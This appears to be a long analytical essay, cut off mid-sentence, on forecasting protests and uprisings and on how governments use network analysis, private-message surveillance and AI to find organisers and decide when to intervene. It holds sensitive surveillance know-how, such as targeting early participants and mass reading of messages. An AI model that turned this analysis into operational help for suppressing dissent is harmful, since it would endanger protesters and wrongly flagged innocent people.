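Contest questions are also written by people who have already noticed that an event might happen. A ministry watching for unexpected protests has to cover a huge number of places and days, almost all of them without a protest, which makes an excellent Brier score easy to get. In the Weibo data, a forecaster who gave every prefecture a zero chance of a strike every day would have had a Brier score of about 0.0004, far better than any superforecaster's, but would have missed all 130 strikes.

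## Why the first surge is harder to forecast than what follows

In June 2013, a rise in transport fares from 3 reais to 3.20 set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS was already running there, and Muthiah and colleagues list the episode as both a success and a failure for the system. It missed the first jump in protests but forecast the much larger rise that followed, the spread from city to city, and the involvement of the general population rather than one group such as students.

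By late June, forecasting had become much easier. Brazil was hosting the Confederations Cup, an international football tournament, and most of the protests and most of EMBERS's warnings were in the host cities. On 26 June, EMBERS forecast a protest in Fortaleza. The city hosted a semi-final the next day, and about 5,000 people clashed with police near the stadium. Anyone who followed the news and had the fixture list might have predicted this too, but the fixture list would not have helped them forecast the fare protests that started the wave.

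Mexico followed a similar sequence in 2014. In late September, police opened fire on protesting students, and 43 students went missing. National protests surged in early October. EMBERS forecast the surge about three days ahead, but after the shooting and disappearances that caused it.

### Software faults and deeper limits

EMBERS also failed on two protests that better software could have forecast. One was on 1 December 2014, when crowds across Mexico demanded President Peña Nieto's resignation. The system had predicted a nationwide protest for that day, but not the individual cities or the scale. Protesters had chosen the anniversary of his inauguration, and Twitter users wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise as a date.

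In March 2015, around a million Brazilians protested against corruption and demanded President Rousseff's removal. This time EMBERS picked up the onset but missed the sudden growth. The team had recently switched to a date-reading program that did not support Portuguese, so it had translated the program's Spanish rules. The translation worked badly, and the planned-protest model missed announcements until the team fixed the rules.

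Growth is therefore not always the easier part to forecast. But in both of these cases people had published the date, and a current language model would probably have read it correctly. Reading dates more accurately would not have let anyone predict in June 2013 that this fare rise would bring out millions.

Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether a forecaster knows the cause and the timing:

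| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing known | Planned events | Recurring events |
| Timing unknown | Spontaneous events | Black swan events |

Parties, unions and student groups announce planned events, and EMBERS forecast these well. The example of a recurring event is the protest by the mothers of people who disappeared under the dictatorships in Argentina and Chile, who gather in the same square on the same day of the week. (Everyone knows why they protest, so "cause unknown" is an odd label, but a forecaster needs only the timetable.)

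Spontaneous events happen when something triggers long-standing anger, and the team's main example is Brazil in 2013. A forecaster has to know about the anger and also identify which incident will trigger it. Black swans are rare events that nobody foresees, such as the rise of the Islamic State. The researchers thought it might be impossible to forecast how black swans begin, but expected models to track their momentum afterwards.

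One test of EMBERS seems more encouraging. For each month, the researchers used the previous three months to estimate the number of protests for each combination of country, type of protester and reason. They called a combination surprising if the actual number differed from this estimate by more than five standard deviations, as in Brazil in June 2013 and Venezuela in February 2014. They compared the recall of EMBERS on these events with that of the three-month model, and concluded that EMBERS could forecast such surges consistently.

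The test covered whole months, so a system could miss the first days of a wave, catch the many protests that followed and still have a high recall. EMBERS did roughly this in Brazil. Of the thirteen examples the team lists, four are the second month of a wave already on the list. Two concern protests linked to the 2014 World Cup, whose dates were public. The simple model was also bound to do badly, because the researchers had picked events that broke with the pattern of the previous three months.

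### How small errors change the forecast

Even a government with good data on private opinion could fail to forecast an onset. Kuran's ten-person society shows why. In its calm version, the thresholds are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

and only one person protests. Suppose the government measures these thresholds with an error of up to one person, or ten percentage points. If it reads one of the 2s as a 1 and gets everything else right, it will forecast nine protesters. An error of ten points in a single threshold has moved the forecast from 10 per cent of the society to 90 per cent.

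Errors in all ten thresholds make the forecast even less reliable. If each measurement is equally likely to be one too low, correct or one too high, the government will forecast the right number of protesters only about 30 per cent of the time. It will forecast no protest 33 per cent of the time, and a protest by at least half the society 18 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that one of the 2s really is a 1, so that nine people will protest. With the same errors, the government will forecast a protest by at least half the society only 33 per cent of the time. So this forecast is less than twice as likely in a society where nine people will protest as in one where a single person will.

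In a large city, random measurement errors mostly cancel out when the government adds up people's thresholds, although they make the thresholds look more spread out than they are. A bigger sample won't correct an error that most of the measurements share. If a video of a police beating lowers most people's thresholds by ten points overnight, yesterday's measurements will be too high for most people.

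A government can therefore measure a society's volatility, which Kuran calls its revolutionary potential, without knowing when people will revolt. Kuran compared his subject to medical research on why apparently healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. A doctor can often tell which patients are at high risk without being able to predict when an attack will happen.

### Whether revolutions will go on surprising people

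Kuran (1995) argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that concealed preferences would keep producing revolutions that nobody expected. But Randall Collins, writing in the same *American Journal of Sociology* symposium on prediction, thought that prediction was possible with the right theory and accurate data, and offered his own forecast of the Soviet collapse as evidence.

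Collins's theory concerned the long-term weakening of states. In a later essay for History News Network, he contrasted such breakdowns with "tipping point" revolutions, in which crowds mobilise until the rulers lose their nerve and flee. He put the Arab Spring in the second group. If that distinction is right, he and Kuran were partly forecasting different things: state weakness, which analysts can measure over years, and tipping points, which crowds may reach in days.

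Slantchev and Matush reject the claim that nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, but they concede that those who thought communism was bound to collapse could not say when it would. The French sociologist Chazel saw some merit in the case for unpredictability, because it is so uncertain whether people will mobilise.

Kuran's prediction is fairly safe, since a single unforeseen revolution is enough to confirm it. It would hold even if governments learned to foresee nine uprisings out of ten. For a ruler who hopes to prevent them, the share that remains unforeseen matters much more than whether it ever reaches zero.

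Kuran's model assumes that people know what they want and conceal it. The sociologist Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, doubted even this, at least for Iran in 1978. He argued that the movement itself changes people's answers to the three questions a pollster might use to forecast a revolution: whether they support protest, how large a protest would have to be before they joined, and whether they expect it to grow that large.

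Mehdi Bazargan, a long-standing liberal opponent of the Shah, still favoured a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978. On 22 October he tried to persuade Khomeini to accept the Shah's offer of elections. He failed, but sided with Khomeini anyway. A left-wing woman recalled that she decided Islam was a great religion after seeing demonstrations in which millions took part. Even if everyone had answered honestly, a survey in 1977 would have missed both changes of mind, because neither had happened yet.

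Kurzman distinguishes this confusion from ordinary uncertainty. People who bet on a football match don't know who will win, but they know the rules, whereas people in a revolution no longer do. Kurzman thought he could say roughly how many other marchers would make it worthwhile for him to join a demonstration in Washington. But he could not say what he would do in an American revolution, although he studied revolutions for a living. EMBERS did best on routine protest, which fits this distinction fairly well.

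This argument has limits. Insurers forecast the number of car accidents fairly accurately, although few drivers expect to have one, so a model might forecast a protest even if the participants can't predict their own behaviour. Kurzman also relies heavily on what participants said, and they may exaggerate how spontaneous a movement was. He cites Francesca Polletta's work on the American civil rights sit-ins of the early 1960s, which activists described as breaking out like a fever. Other accounts show that the sit-ins took a good deal of organising. Police who had watched the organisers would probably have been less surprised than the activists said they were.

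### How well models forecast uprisings

The best-known success in forecasting unrest by country covered a broader category than mass protest. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) examined the start of civil wars and the breakdown of democracies between 1955 and 2003. Using only a few variables, its model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable two years in advance, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

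How useful this is depends on the base rate, or how common the event is among the countries examined. Suppose 2 countries in 100 will become unstable in the next two years, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable countries. On average it will flag 1.6 of the 2 unstable countries, along with about 20 of the 98 stable ones. Only about one warning in 13 will be right, and even a correct warning won't show when in those two years the instability will begin.

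*The Future Is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby and colleagues, 2020) found that the model's accuracy peaked from 1995 to 2004, the years the original study used to validate it, and then declined. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. The causes of instability seem to change, so a model trained on past cases can lose accuracy without anyone noticing until it fails.

*Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2017) compares four kinds of explanation for major nonviolent uprisings: grievances, modernisation, the resources available to protesters, and political opportunities. The model based on political opportunities did best, including on data not used to build it. Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest predictors from all four and tried to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012. The results were mixed, and they took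 this as a reason to put more weight on people's choices and less on a country's underlying conditions.

Five years later, Pinckney and Rezaee Daryakenari (2022) wrote in *When the Levee Breaks* that no earlier attempt had forecast mainly unarmed conflicts with high accuracy. They thought the choice of statistical methods might partly explain this, and compared eight machine learning algorithms. All of these studies forecast by country and year, which is too coarse for police to act on.

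Information about a conflict that is already developing helps more. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, used event data to track how conflicts escalate. Their model forecast the start of civil wars better than models based on countries' structural characteristics, and over shorter periods than had usually been possible. The first surge of a protest wave may have very little of the visible build-up that often precedes a civil war.

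### Bangladesh, day by day

Once protest has begun, a forecaster has much more information. Siddiqui and Roy (2025), in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*, studied the uprising that ended Sheikh Hasina's fifteen-year rule in August 2024. They tried to forecast the daily number of protest events nationwide, using records of protests and political violence from 1 June to 5 August. As in the Bolivian study, each forecast used only earlier data.

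The best model tested used XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. Its forecasts accounted for about 65 per cent of the day-to-day variation in events (R² = 0.646), with an average error of 8.3 events. The most useful predictor was the recent use of excessive force against protesters. The records could contain little of this before protests began, so the model depended on information that becomes plentiful only after the first surge.

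The true accuracy was probably lower. The data cover 66 days, and some were used only for training, so the score is based on at most 65 forecasts. Siddiqui and Roy used the same out-of-sample scores to decide how many days of past data to give the model, and choosing the predictors by hand raised R² from 0.606 to 0.646. They also marked certain days as "major events" after the uprising was over. A forecaster in July 2024 would not have known which days would later look important.

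They also did not compare the model with a simple forecast that tomorrow will resemble today. In their own regressions, protest on one day was strongly associated with protest on the next, so this forecast might have done quite well, as the record of past roadblocks did in Bolivia.

Another limitation of models built from decision trees is that they tend to underestimate a record surge on its first day, though they improve once their data includes some large counts. Siddiqui and Roy also tested a random forest, which forecasts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict more protests in a day than the highest daily count in that data. XGBoost is not strictly bound by that maximum, but it too predicts poorly beyond the range of its training data.

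The relationship between deaths and protests also changed. Before 16 July, when police killed a student in an attack caught on video, deaths in one part of the country had no clear effect on the number of protests there the next day. From that date on, more deaths led to more protests. A model trained on the first six weeks could not have learned this, and would have begun to learn it only as the uprising grew.

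### What private messages could add

Private data poses the most serious challenge to this pessimism about forecasting onsets. Kuran told Mounk that if people had their preferences written on their foreheads, anyone could easily see that they were about to topple the Romanovs. Someone may text a sister to complain about the president, or ask a chatbot whether it is safe to join Friday's march. A government that could read both messages would come fairly close to knowing people's private preferences.

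Access to private messages would greatly reduce a government's uncertainty about how many people are discontented. Open posts missed much of this discontent because people were careful about what they published. Private messages would also reveal some of the reasons for people's anger and how it varied between cities. The estimates would still contain errors, especially if people suspected that the state was reading their messages and began to falsify their preferences there too.

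Timing would remain much more uncertain. A government that read private messages would learn of marches that organisers were planning in secret, perhaps several days ahead. For spontaneous protests, it could watch people's intentions change after a trigger instead of relying on outdated measurements from the day before. But it might get only a few hours' notice, as in Maoming.

Before a trigger, the messages may not show whether people will protest. In November 1978 the Shah's security police reported that "everyone is asking everyone what is going to happen". Kurzman describes Iranians in those months striking up conversations with strangers to find out what others meant to do. A government that had read every word would have learned that the country was on edge and that most people were waiting to see what everyone else did. Some who later joined would have said, truthfully, that they did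 not intend to.

If the government kept its findings secret, citizens would be as uncertain as before about whether others would protest, so one large crowd could still change their expectations in an afternoon. Early intervention could also make the remaining protests harder to predict, because announced protests would be the easiest to stop.

A government can look for likely leaders long before it has any idea when the first surge will come. Messages record who writes to whom, who invites others to meetings and whose plans people pass on.

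## Finding organisers and tracing how protest spreads

A forecast from a system like EMBERS gives the police a date, a city and a broad group such as students, but it does not identify the organisers. Network analysis uses records of who is linked to whom to find groups, organisers and the routes by which protest spreads.

A network consists of nodes, which here are usually people, and links, which are any recorded connections between two people, such as a phone call or a repost. Centrality measures how important someone's position in the network is. The simplest version counts a person's links. Another counts how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others, so somebody with only two contacts can score highly if they are the only connection between two groups of friends. A community is a set of people with many links to one another and few to anyone else, such as a congregation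 or a university department.

The usual data are posts, phone records, locations and faces. Posts show who follows, mentions or reposts whom. Phone records show who called whom and when, even without the content of the calls. If two phones are often in the same place at the same time, their owners may know each other. Cameras with facial recognition can pick out people who attended the same gatherings. China's policing platform in Xinjiang combines several of these sources. Any of these links can mislead, since commuters on the same train share a location every morning, and a plumber with many customers may have phone records much like an organiser's.

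### From a forecast to names

Some forecasts already identify individual social media accounts. In *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest*, Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014) searched Twitter and the blogging site Tumblr for announcements of protests in the ten countries that EMBERS covered. One day in March 2013, they collected 144,167 tweets containing words related to unrest. Of these, 1,512 also mentioned a future date, and the software could find a location for only 36 of those, few enough for one person to read. Each forecast included the tweets behind it and links to the accounts of everyone who had retweeted them. This was meant to let an analyst check the forecast, but a police officer could use the same page as a list of people who had helped publicise a march.

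The study also shows how much people's contacts can reveal about them, even when they disclose very little themselves. Few Twitter users publish their location, so the software estimated it for about 92 million users from the locations of the people they exchanged messages with. When the researchers tested it on users whose location they knew, half the estimates were within about 7 kilometres, but some were off by thousands of kilometres.

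Someone who retweets an announcement is not necessarily an organiser, and the announced march may never happen. Between July and November 2013 the system made 2,596 forecasts, of which 1,192 (46 per cent) matched a news report of a protest on the exact date forecast and within 100 kilometres of the forecast location.

Muthiah and colleagues report that EMBERS's Twitter models also picked out an individual, Leopoldo López, as a leader of Venezuela's 2014 protests. But López was already a major opposition figure, so the government had little need for software to notice him, and finding an unknown organiser is much harder.

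### Cascades on Twitter

Links between people can also help forecast unrest. Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, tested the kind of cascades model that EMBERS used. They started with 353 million tweets from Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, a tenth of all those posted there between May 2012 and November 2013. They kept the roughly 12 million that contained at least three items from a list of about 900 words, phrases and names connected with unrest.

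As in EMBERS, the model traced each cascade from one user to that user's followers and on to theirs. It added a follower's tweet if the tweet was in the filtered set and came within a fixed time, such as four hours. The second tweet did not have to mention the first, so a cascade could link people who were reacting separately to the same news. The researchers therefore also built cascades from mentions and retweets, which are better evidence that one person influenced another. For each day, they measured the cascades' size, duration and growth rate, then used a regression to estimate the probability of a protest somewhere in the country.

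On 21 test days in November 2013, the model was right 95 per cent of the time in Mexico and 76 per cent in Brazil and Venezuela. It did better than a model based only on whether there had been a protest the day before, and than one based on the number of tweets. But with so few days, one more mistake would have lowered the accuracy by almost five percentage points. The researchers also reported each model's accuracy at the cutoff that gave the best result, which probably overstates how accurate they all are.

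They then trained the model on data up to May 2013 and tested it on Brazil's protests that June. There were protests on 29 of the 30 days, so predicting one every day would have been right 97 per cent of the time. The model was right 83 per cent of the time, which Cadena and colleagues present as evidence that it could predict even a black swan. It gave alerts on 26 days, including the only day without a protest, and missed the protests on the other four. But its probabilities peaked on the days when the protests became nationwide and violent, so the cascades may have contained information about the scale of protest, which EMBERS's warnings lacked.

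In the same study, the researchers tested how many people it takes to produce a large cascade. They rebuilt some of the largest cascades with only some of the original users. Even when they kept the best-connected people, they needed 80 per cent of the users to get a cascade 80 per cent as large. They concluded that a few users do not drive the formation of cascades. Some people did matter more than others, since removing 10 to 20 per cent of users could shrink a cascade considerably. But the researchers were deleting people from an old record, which can't show how everyone else would have reacted to their disappearance.

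### When one person is decisive

The threshold model gives a clearer idea of when one person can decide whether a march grows. In the ten-person society where nine people end up protesting, the thresholds are

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

As before, the police can stop this protest by detaining one person. Without the person whose threshold is 1, it stops at one participant.

Now suppose the society has twenty people, with two at each threshold:

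0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10, 10

If the police do nothing, all twenty people join. If they detain any one person, the other nineteen still join. For example, if they detain one of the two starters, the other still brings out both people with a threshold of 1. That makes three protesters, which is enough to bring out everyone with a threshold of 2 or 3, and so on until all nineteen have joined. The larger protest survives because whenever one person is missing, somebody else can bring out the next.

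This protection depends on people responding to the number of protesters. If they respond instead to the share of the population protesting, with thresholds of 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, the larger society is as fragile as the smaller one. A single starter among the nineteen people left is only about 5 per cent, so the people waiting for 10 per cent stay at home and the protest again stops at one person. Real people probably respond to both. A person may feel safe in a crowd of 5,000 whatever the size of the city, but still hesitate if most of their friends are staying away.

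In the ten-person society, detaining the person with threshold 1 stops the protest because of when that person would have joined. The person need not be prominent or well connected. Phone records don't directly measure when someone would join a protest. Network analysis finds people who have many links or connect separate groups. Some of them may also be willing to protest early, but a government would need other evidence to know.

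### When removing leaders works

In the examples so far, everyone can see the whole crowd. Siegel (2009), in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, built a model in which people respond only to those they know. Each person has a motivation of their own, b, and takes part when

b − (1 − p) > 0

where p is the share of that person's contacts who are already taking part. Someone whose b is above 1 will protest alone, and someone whose b is zero or less will never protest.

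Whether a protest spreads can depend on the position of the person who starts it. Suppose six people form a star, with one woman in the centre and five people linked only to her. If she is the one willing to protest alone, each of the others sees their only contact protesting, and all five join. If the person willing to protest alone is one of the outer five, the woman in the centre sees only a fifth of her contacts protesting, and she joins only if her b is above 0.8. Otherwise the protest stops at one person, even though the group has the same number of people willing to protest alone as before.

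But a map of links is of limited use without good information about motivation. Siegel also considered an infinitely large population in which everyone is linked to everyone else and motivations follow a bell curve with an average of 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.23, 9 per cent of people take part, but if it is 0.25, 99 per cent do. A government that knew every link in this society could still forecast a small protest when nearly everyone would join, because it had slightly underestimated how much people's motivations vary.

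In a later article, Siegel, in *When Does Repression Work?* (2011), added a state that removes participants by means such as imprisonment, exile or killing. It acts only against people who have already begun to take part, so the model is mainly about suppression. The state removes people either at random or starting with those who have the most links. Each result is an average over 1,000 simulations, with 1,000 people in each. How much the choice matters depends on the type of network:

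| Network | What it resembles | Effect of concentrating on the best-connected participants |
|---|---|---|
| Small world | Cities and suburbs, where many people have some distant contacts | About the same as removing people at random |
| Village | Close-knit groups with few outside contacts | About the same as removing people at random |
| Opinion leader | A few people who each influence many followers | Very effective if the leaders are divided, much less so if they are united |
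| Hierarchy | Leaders who reach followers through deputies | Similar, but united leaders are more vulnerable if followers have many links to one another |

When leaders are divided over a protest, the state can end it by removing those who support it, because their followers then take their cue from the leaders who stayed at home. In one simulation with 200 people, the state ended the protest by removing 36 of them, and participation never reached 24 per cent. If all the leaders support the protest, those who remain can keep it going, and the same redundancy protected the society of twenty.

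In a hierarchy, many links among followers raise participation when there is no repression. But followers in this version of the model are less keen to protest than their leaders, so when the state cuts them off from the leadership, they mostly see other reluctant followers, and participation falls.

In cities and villages without leaders, the general level of discontent matters much more. If many people need little encouragement to protest, others quickly replace those the state removes. Siegel therefore expected general information about dissatisfaction to predict the effect of repression there better than a detailed record of people's connections. Extra links between distant groups also help a protest survive, because the state is less likely to cut every route by which the protest could spread.

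Speed can make up for all of this. In every type of network, the state could stop a protest by removing participants before their contacts had responded to them. Beyond a certain speed, faster removal also reduced the total number of people removed. This is a serious argument that surveillance could protect a government, since spotting the first participants quickly may be enough even if the state does not know who the leaders are.

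These results change if repression makes people angry. Siegel ran further simulations in which the state removed people at random, and anyone linked to a removed person became more willing to protest. In an opinion-leader network with divided leaders, when removals were slow, very little anger was enough to raise peak participation to nearly 100 per cent, about three times its level without anger. Fear had the opposite effect. Siegel chose the strength of these emotions, so the model can't predict which of them a real wave of arrests would produce.

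The models have been tested only loosely against real events. In Iraq's parliamentary election of January 2005, voters faced the threat of violence. Siegel judged that the religious network around Grand Ayatollah Ali Sistani, who wanted people to vote, was more united than the one around Muqtada al-Sadr, and so expected it to hold up better. Sistani's aims did receive much more support, but Siegel acknowledged that the data were too limited to rule out other explanations, such as Sistani's aims having been more popular from the start.

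### People at the edge of the network

Evidence from protests suggests that people with few connections can matter more than leaders. In *Spontaneous Collective Action*, Steinert-Threlkeld (2017) combined geolocated social media messages with daily records of protests in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa over 14 months in 2010 and 2011. He also counted each user's connections. Changes in the level of protest were associated with the activity of people at the edge of the network, who had few connections. People at the core, who had many, had no effect, and there was some evidence that their attempts to mobilise others led to fewer protests. He concluded that protests result from "decentralized coordination of individuals", as quoted by UCLA Luskin, the public policy school where he worked.

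Governments can misidentify a protest's organisers, as Egypt's did in 2011. After a large crowd briefly occupied Cairo's Tahrir Square on 25 January, President Mubarak's government jailed many leaders of the Muslim Brotherhood, the best-organised opposition movement. It assumed that nobody else could have mobilised so many people, but the leaders had not sanctioned the protests.

In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) studied how messages spread on Twitter during several protest movements, including the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey. They divided users into layers, from a small and very active core to a much larger group at the edge who posted little. Each person at the edge contributed less than each person in the core, but there were so many of them that together they did about as much as the core to spread the protesters' messages.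 The pattern was weaker in online discussions unrelated to mass protest.

*Signs of criticality in social explosions* (2024) cites a finding by Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues that poorly connected users overtake the most central ones during bursts of activity. In the simulations in *Social Networks, Protest, and Repression*, mass mobilisation did not depend on how densely the first protesters were linked to one another. If that is right, even a complete map of the first protesters' friendships would not show whether their protest was about to become a mass movement.

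These studies don't prove that organisers are unimportant. A trade union official with 50 followers on Twitter would count as peripheral in them, even if she could bring out 5,000 workers. Day-to-day changes in protest also don't show what leaders did years earlier, such as training activists or setting up the groups that later turned out. And Barberá and colleagues measured how far messages travelled online, which may be a poor guide to how many people went to the square.

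The evidence fits Siegel's distinction between types of network. Arresting leaders is most likely to work where participation depends on a few people and other leaders oppose the protest. It is much less likely to work where thousands of people, each with a modest number of contacts, are bringing out their friends.

### Watching everyone

If almost anyone may help a protest grow, a government could try to watch everyone. Until recently, this would have taken far too many staff. Compton and colleagues filtered hundreds of millions of posts down to a few dozen so that a person could read them. A language model can now read ordinary people's messages in bulk and summarise what each person seems to be planning. With access to private messages, a government would no longer have to concentrate on known activists.

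This would partly solve the problem. The police could notice hundreds of little-known people arranging to meet, even if no leader had told them to. They might also react sooner, which in Siegel's simulations could be enough to stop a protest in any type of network.

But Siegel's simulated state always knows who is taking part and can remove them at whatever rate the model sets. Real police forces have limited officers and cells. A government may be able to detain all 300 people planning a march, but if 300,000 are on their way to the centre of Leipzig, knowing their names does little to help the police stop them that evening, although it could help with arrests afterwards.

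The police also have to tell future protesters from everyone else. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 organisers, and a system classifies 99 per cent of both organisers and non-organisers correctly. On average it will flag 99 organisers and about 10,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged will be an organiser. AI can reduce the work of investigating all 10,000, some of whom will be easy to rule out.

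People at the edge are harder to identify in advance than organisers, because many of them are still waiting to see what others do. Two neighbours may send equally angry messages and have equally few contacts, but one may join after seeing ten friends in the square while the other never joins.

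## How a government decides whether to act on a warning

A warning of protest is rarely certain, so a government has to decide how likely a protest must be before it steps in. Stepping in has drawbacks even when the warning is wrong. Closing a square, for instance, keeps customers out of the shops and takes police away from other work.

### The cutoff

Let p be the probability of a protest if the government does nothing, L the loss that the protest would cause the government, and c the cost of preventing it. If prevention always works, doing nothing costs pL on average and acting costs c. The government does better by acting when

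pL > c, which means p > c/L.

Acting is justified when the forecast probability of unrest exceeds c/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss from unrest. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, any probability above 0.1 per cent is enough.

Few protests do that much damage, but L is an average over all the possible outcomes of a protest, including the ruler's fall. Suppose one protest in 1,000 would bring down the ruler, and losing power is a million times worse for him than closing the square for a day. Then L is 1,000 times c even if the other 999 protests do no harm.

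The cutoff is higher if prevention can fail. If prevention works with probability e, acting saves peL on average and the cutoff becomes c/(eL). A measure that works half the time doubles the cutoff, here to 0.2 per cent. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021), a paper by the economists behind ConflictForecast, applies similar reasoning to armed conflict. In the paper, a policymaker ranks countries by risk and intervenes in the riskiest, choosing the number of interventions that minimises the total cost. Ineffective interventions and imprecise forecasts both make that number smaller. The policymaker is trying to prevent wars, but the same calculation applies to a ruler trying to prevent protests.

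False alarms can also anger people who had no plans to protest. If each false alarm does the government extra harm b, the cutoff rises to (c + b)/(L + b). With c at 1, L at 1,000 and b at 50, the cutoff is about 4.9 per cent, nearly fifty times as high as it is without b. A ruler who badly misjudges this anger will therefore set the cutoff far too high or too low.

The benefit of acting on warnings may only slightly exceed the cost, as the Weibo strike alarm that Qin and colleagues tested shows. It flagged 104,241 prefecture-days, of which 115 came before a strike. Suppose acting on a flag costs one unit and preventing a strike saves 1,000. A government that acted on every flag, and always succeeded, would spend 104,241 units to save 115,000. If each false alarm also did more than about a tenth of a unit of harm, the government would lose overall.

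Some humanitarian schemes release a fixed sum for preset actions before a disaster strikes, once a forecast reaches a preset threshold (Wagner and Jaime, 2020). According to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*, the British Foreign Office has a tool that combines a machine-learning forecast of armed conflict with a simulation of the costs and benefits of intervening. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model* (Ruggieri and Mueller, 2022) presents the tool's output as a benchmark for debate inside the ministry.

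Somebody still has to decide how bad each outcome would be. The European Union's security research institute, EUISS (2024), notes that designers of early warning systems often struggle to define when a political decision must complement the analysis. How sensitive the system should be also depends on the user. Muthiah and colleagues found that some government analysts wanted EMBERS to catch as many protests as possible, and filtered out the false alarms themselves. Others, who were studying a particular country or question, preferred fewer but more accurate warnings.

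### The calibration dilemma

False alarms become a bigger problem when the police are looking for individuals. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the police set a low cutoff for flagging people, they catch more real opponents but also more innocent people, some of whom may turn against the regime as a result. A higher cutoff spares more innocent people but misses more opponents.

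Their example is like the earlier one of 100 organisers in a city of a million, but with only ten real threats. A system that is 99 per cent accurate will catch 9.9 of them on average and again flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged people is a threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. They are right that any fixed error rate produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. But better data and models can lower the error rate, which makes the choice of cutoff much easier. Suppose the system gives everyone a risk score, and the scores of threats and of innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width. The police then raise the cutoff until they flag only about 100 innocent people:

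| Accuracy for both groups at the original cutoff | Result at the original cutoff | Result at the higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Catches 9.9 of 10 threats, flags 10,000 innocent people | Catches 8.2 of 10 threats, flags 100 innocent people |
| 90 per cent | Catches 9 of 10 threats, flags 100,000 innocent people | Catches 1.2 of 10 threats, flags 100 innocent people |

The dilemma is fairly mild with the very accurate system, because the police can cut false alarms by a factor of 100 and still catch about eight of the ten threats. It is severe with the mediocre one, because the same cut would leave them catching about one.

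The 99 per cent figure is an illustration, and real systems are likely to do worse because there are few real threats to train them on. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that citizens evade surveillance and officials distort what they report. They accept that AI helps rulers with narrower tasks, such as recognising someone whose picture is already on file or sorting leads for human reviewers.

Having people check every alert reduces mistakes, but the alerts pile up and the state loses much of the speed that made the system attractive. A language model could check the alerts faster, but if it relied on the same messages as the first system, it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

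Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that rulers will swing between strict and lenient settings, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's sudden retreat from its pandemic controls, including colour-coded health passes, after nationwide protests in November 2022. The example is imperfect, because economic strain also pushed the government to relax the rules, and the controls were mainly meant to stop a virus.

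### When false alarms are affordable

A warning is much more likely to be right when the event it predicts is common. Suppose protests happen on 40 per cent of days, about as often as roadblocks in the Bolivian study. A system flags 80 per cent of protest days (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves 80 per cent of quiet days unflagged (its specificity). Over 100 days, it would flag 32 of the 40 protest days and 12 of the 60 quiet ones, so about 73 per cent of its warnings would be right.

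The Bolivian model fell well short of this because, at its lower cutoff, it also flagged about half of the quiet days. Police could still use such forecasts to plan their shifts, where a wrong forecast does them little harm.

Suppose a country has one uprising every ten years, and a system checks daily whether one is about to begin. With 99 per cent specificity, the system will give about 36 false alarms in a decade. If it also has a 99 per cent chance of detecting the uprising, fewer than 3 per cent of its warnings will be correct. By the cutoff rule, acting on every warning is worthwhile if an uprising would harm the ruler more than about 38 times as much as responding to one warning would.

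Whether a ruler can tolerate 36 false alarms therefore depends mostly on the response to each one. Putting extra police in the capital's main square for a day, 36 times in ten years, is a small burden compared with losing power. Arresting thousands of people 36 times would be ruinous and might cause the uprising the arrests were meant to prevent. The false alarms would probably also cluster in tense periods, when mass arrests are most dangerous.

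A government that ran this test separately for 100 cities would get about one false alarm a day. It would also have no good way of knowing how well the system detects uprisings, because only one happens each decade. It could learn from uprisings in other countries, but those may have different causes.

The base rate of armed conflict depends heavily on how recently a country's last conflict ended. Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever a country at peace has a month with at least one death from armed conflict. Just after a conflict ends, the chance of a new outbreak is close to 40 per cent a month. In countries that have been at peace for more than ten years, it is about 0.2 per cent a month, or once in roughly forty years. Even if a monthly test had 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity, only about one in six of its warnings in those countries would be correct. Almost 90 per cent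 of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict, so a model can score well by predicting relapses and still be poor at forecasting outbreaks in countries that have long been at peace.

### Why the remaining protests are hard to predict

The analysis so far assumes that the opposition does not react to the government's cutoff. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which it does. In each round, citizens may have a grievance. If they do, they want to protest, but only together, and only the opposition can coordinate them. The opposition can announce a protest publicly, plan one secretly, or do nothing. Only secret planning takes effort.

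The regime sees every public announcement and picks up clues about secret plans. It then decides whether to block protest, for example by closing public spaces or cutting off the internet. Blocking costs the regime ρ, and a protest that goes ahead costs it L*. The regime therefore blocks whenever it thinks the probability of protest is above

p* = ρ/L*,

or never if blocking would cost more than the protest. This is the same cutoff rule as before, in different symbols.

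If the regime is willing to block at all, announcing a protest is useless, because the regime then knows that the protest is coming and stops it. The opposition therefore plans in secret or gives up. With B* for the benefit of a protest to the opposition and μ for the cost of secrecy, it goes ahead when

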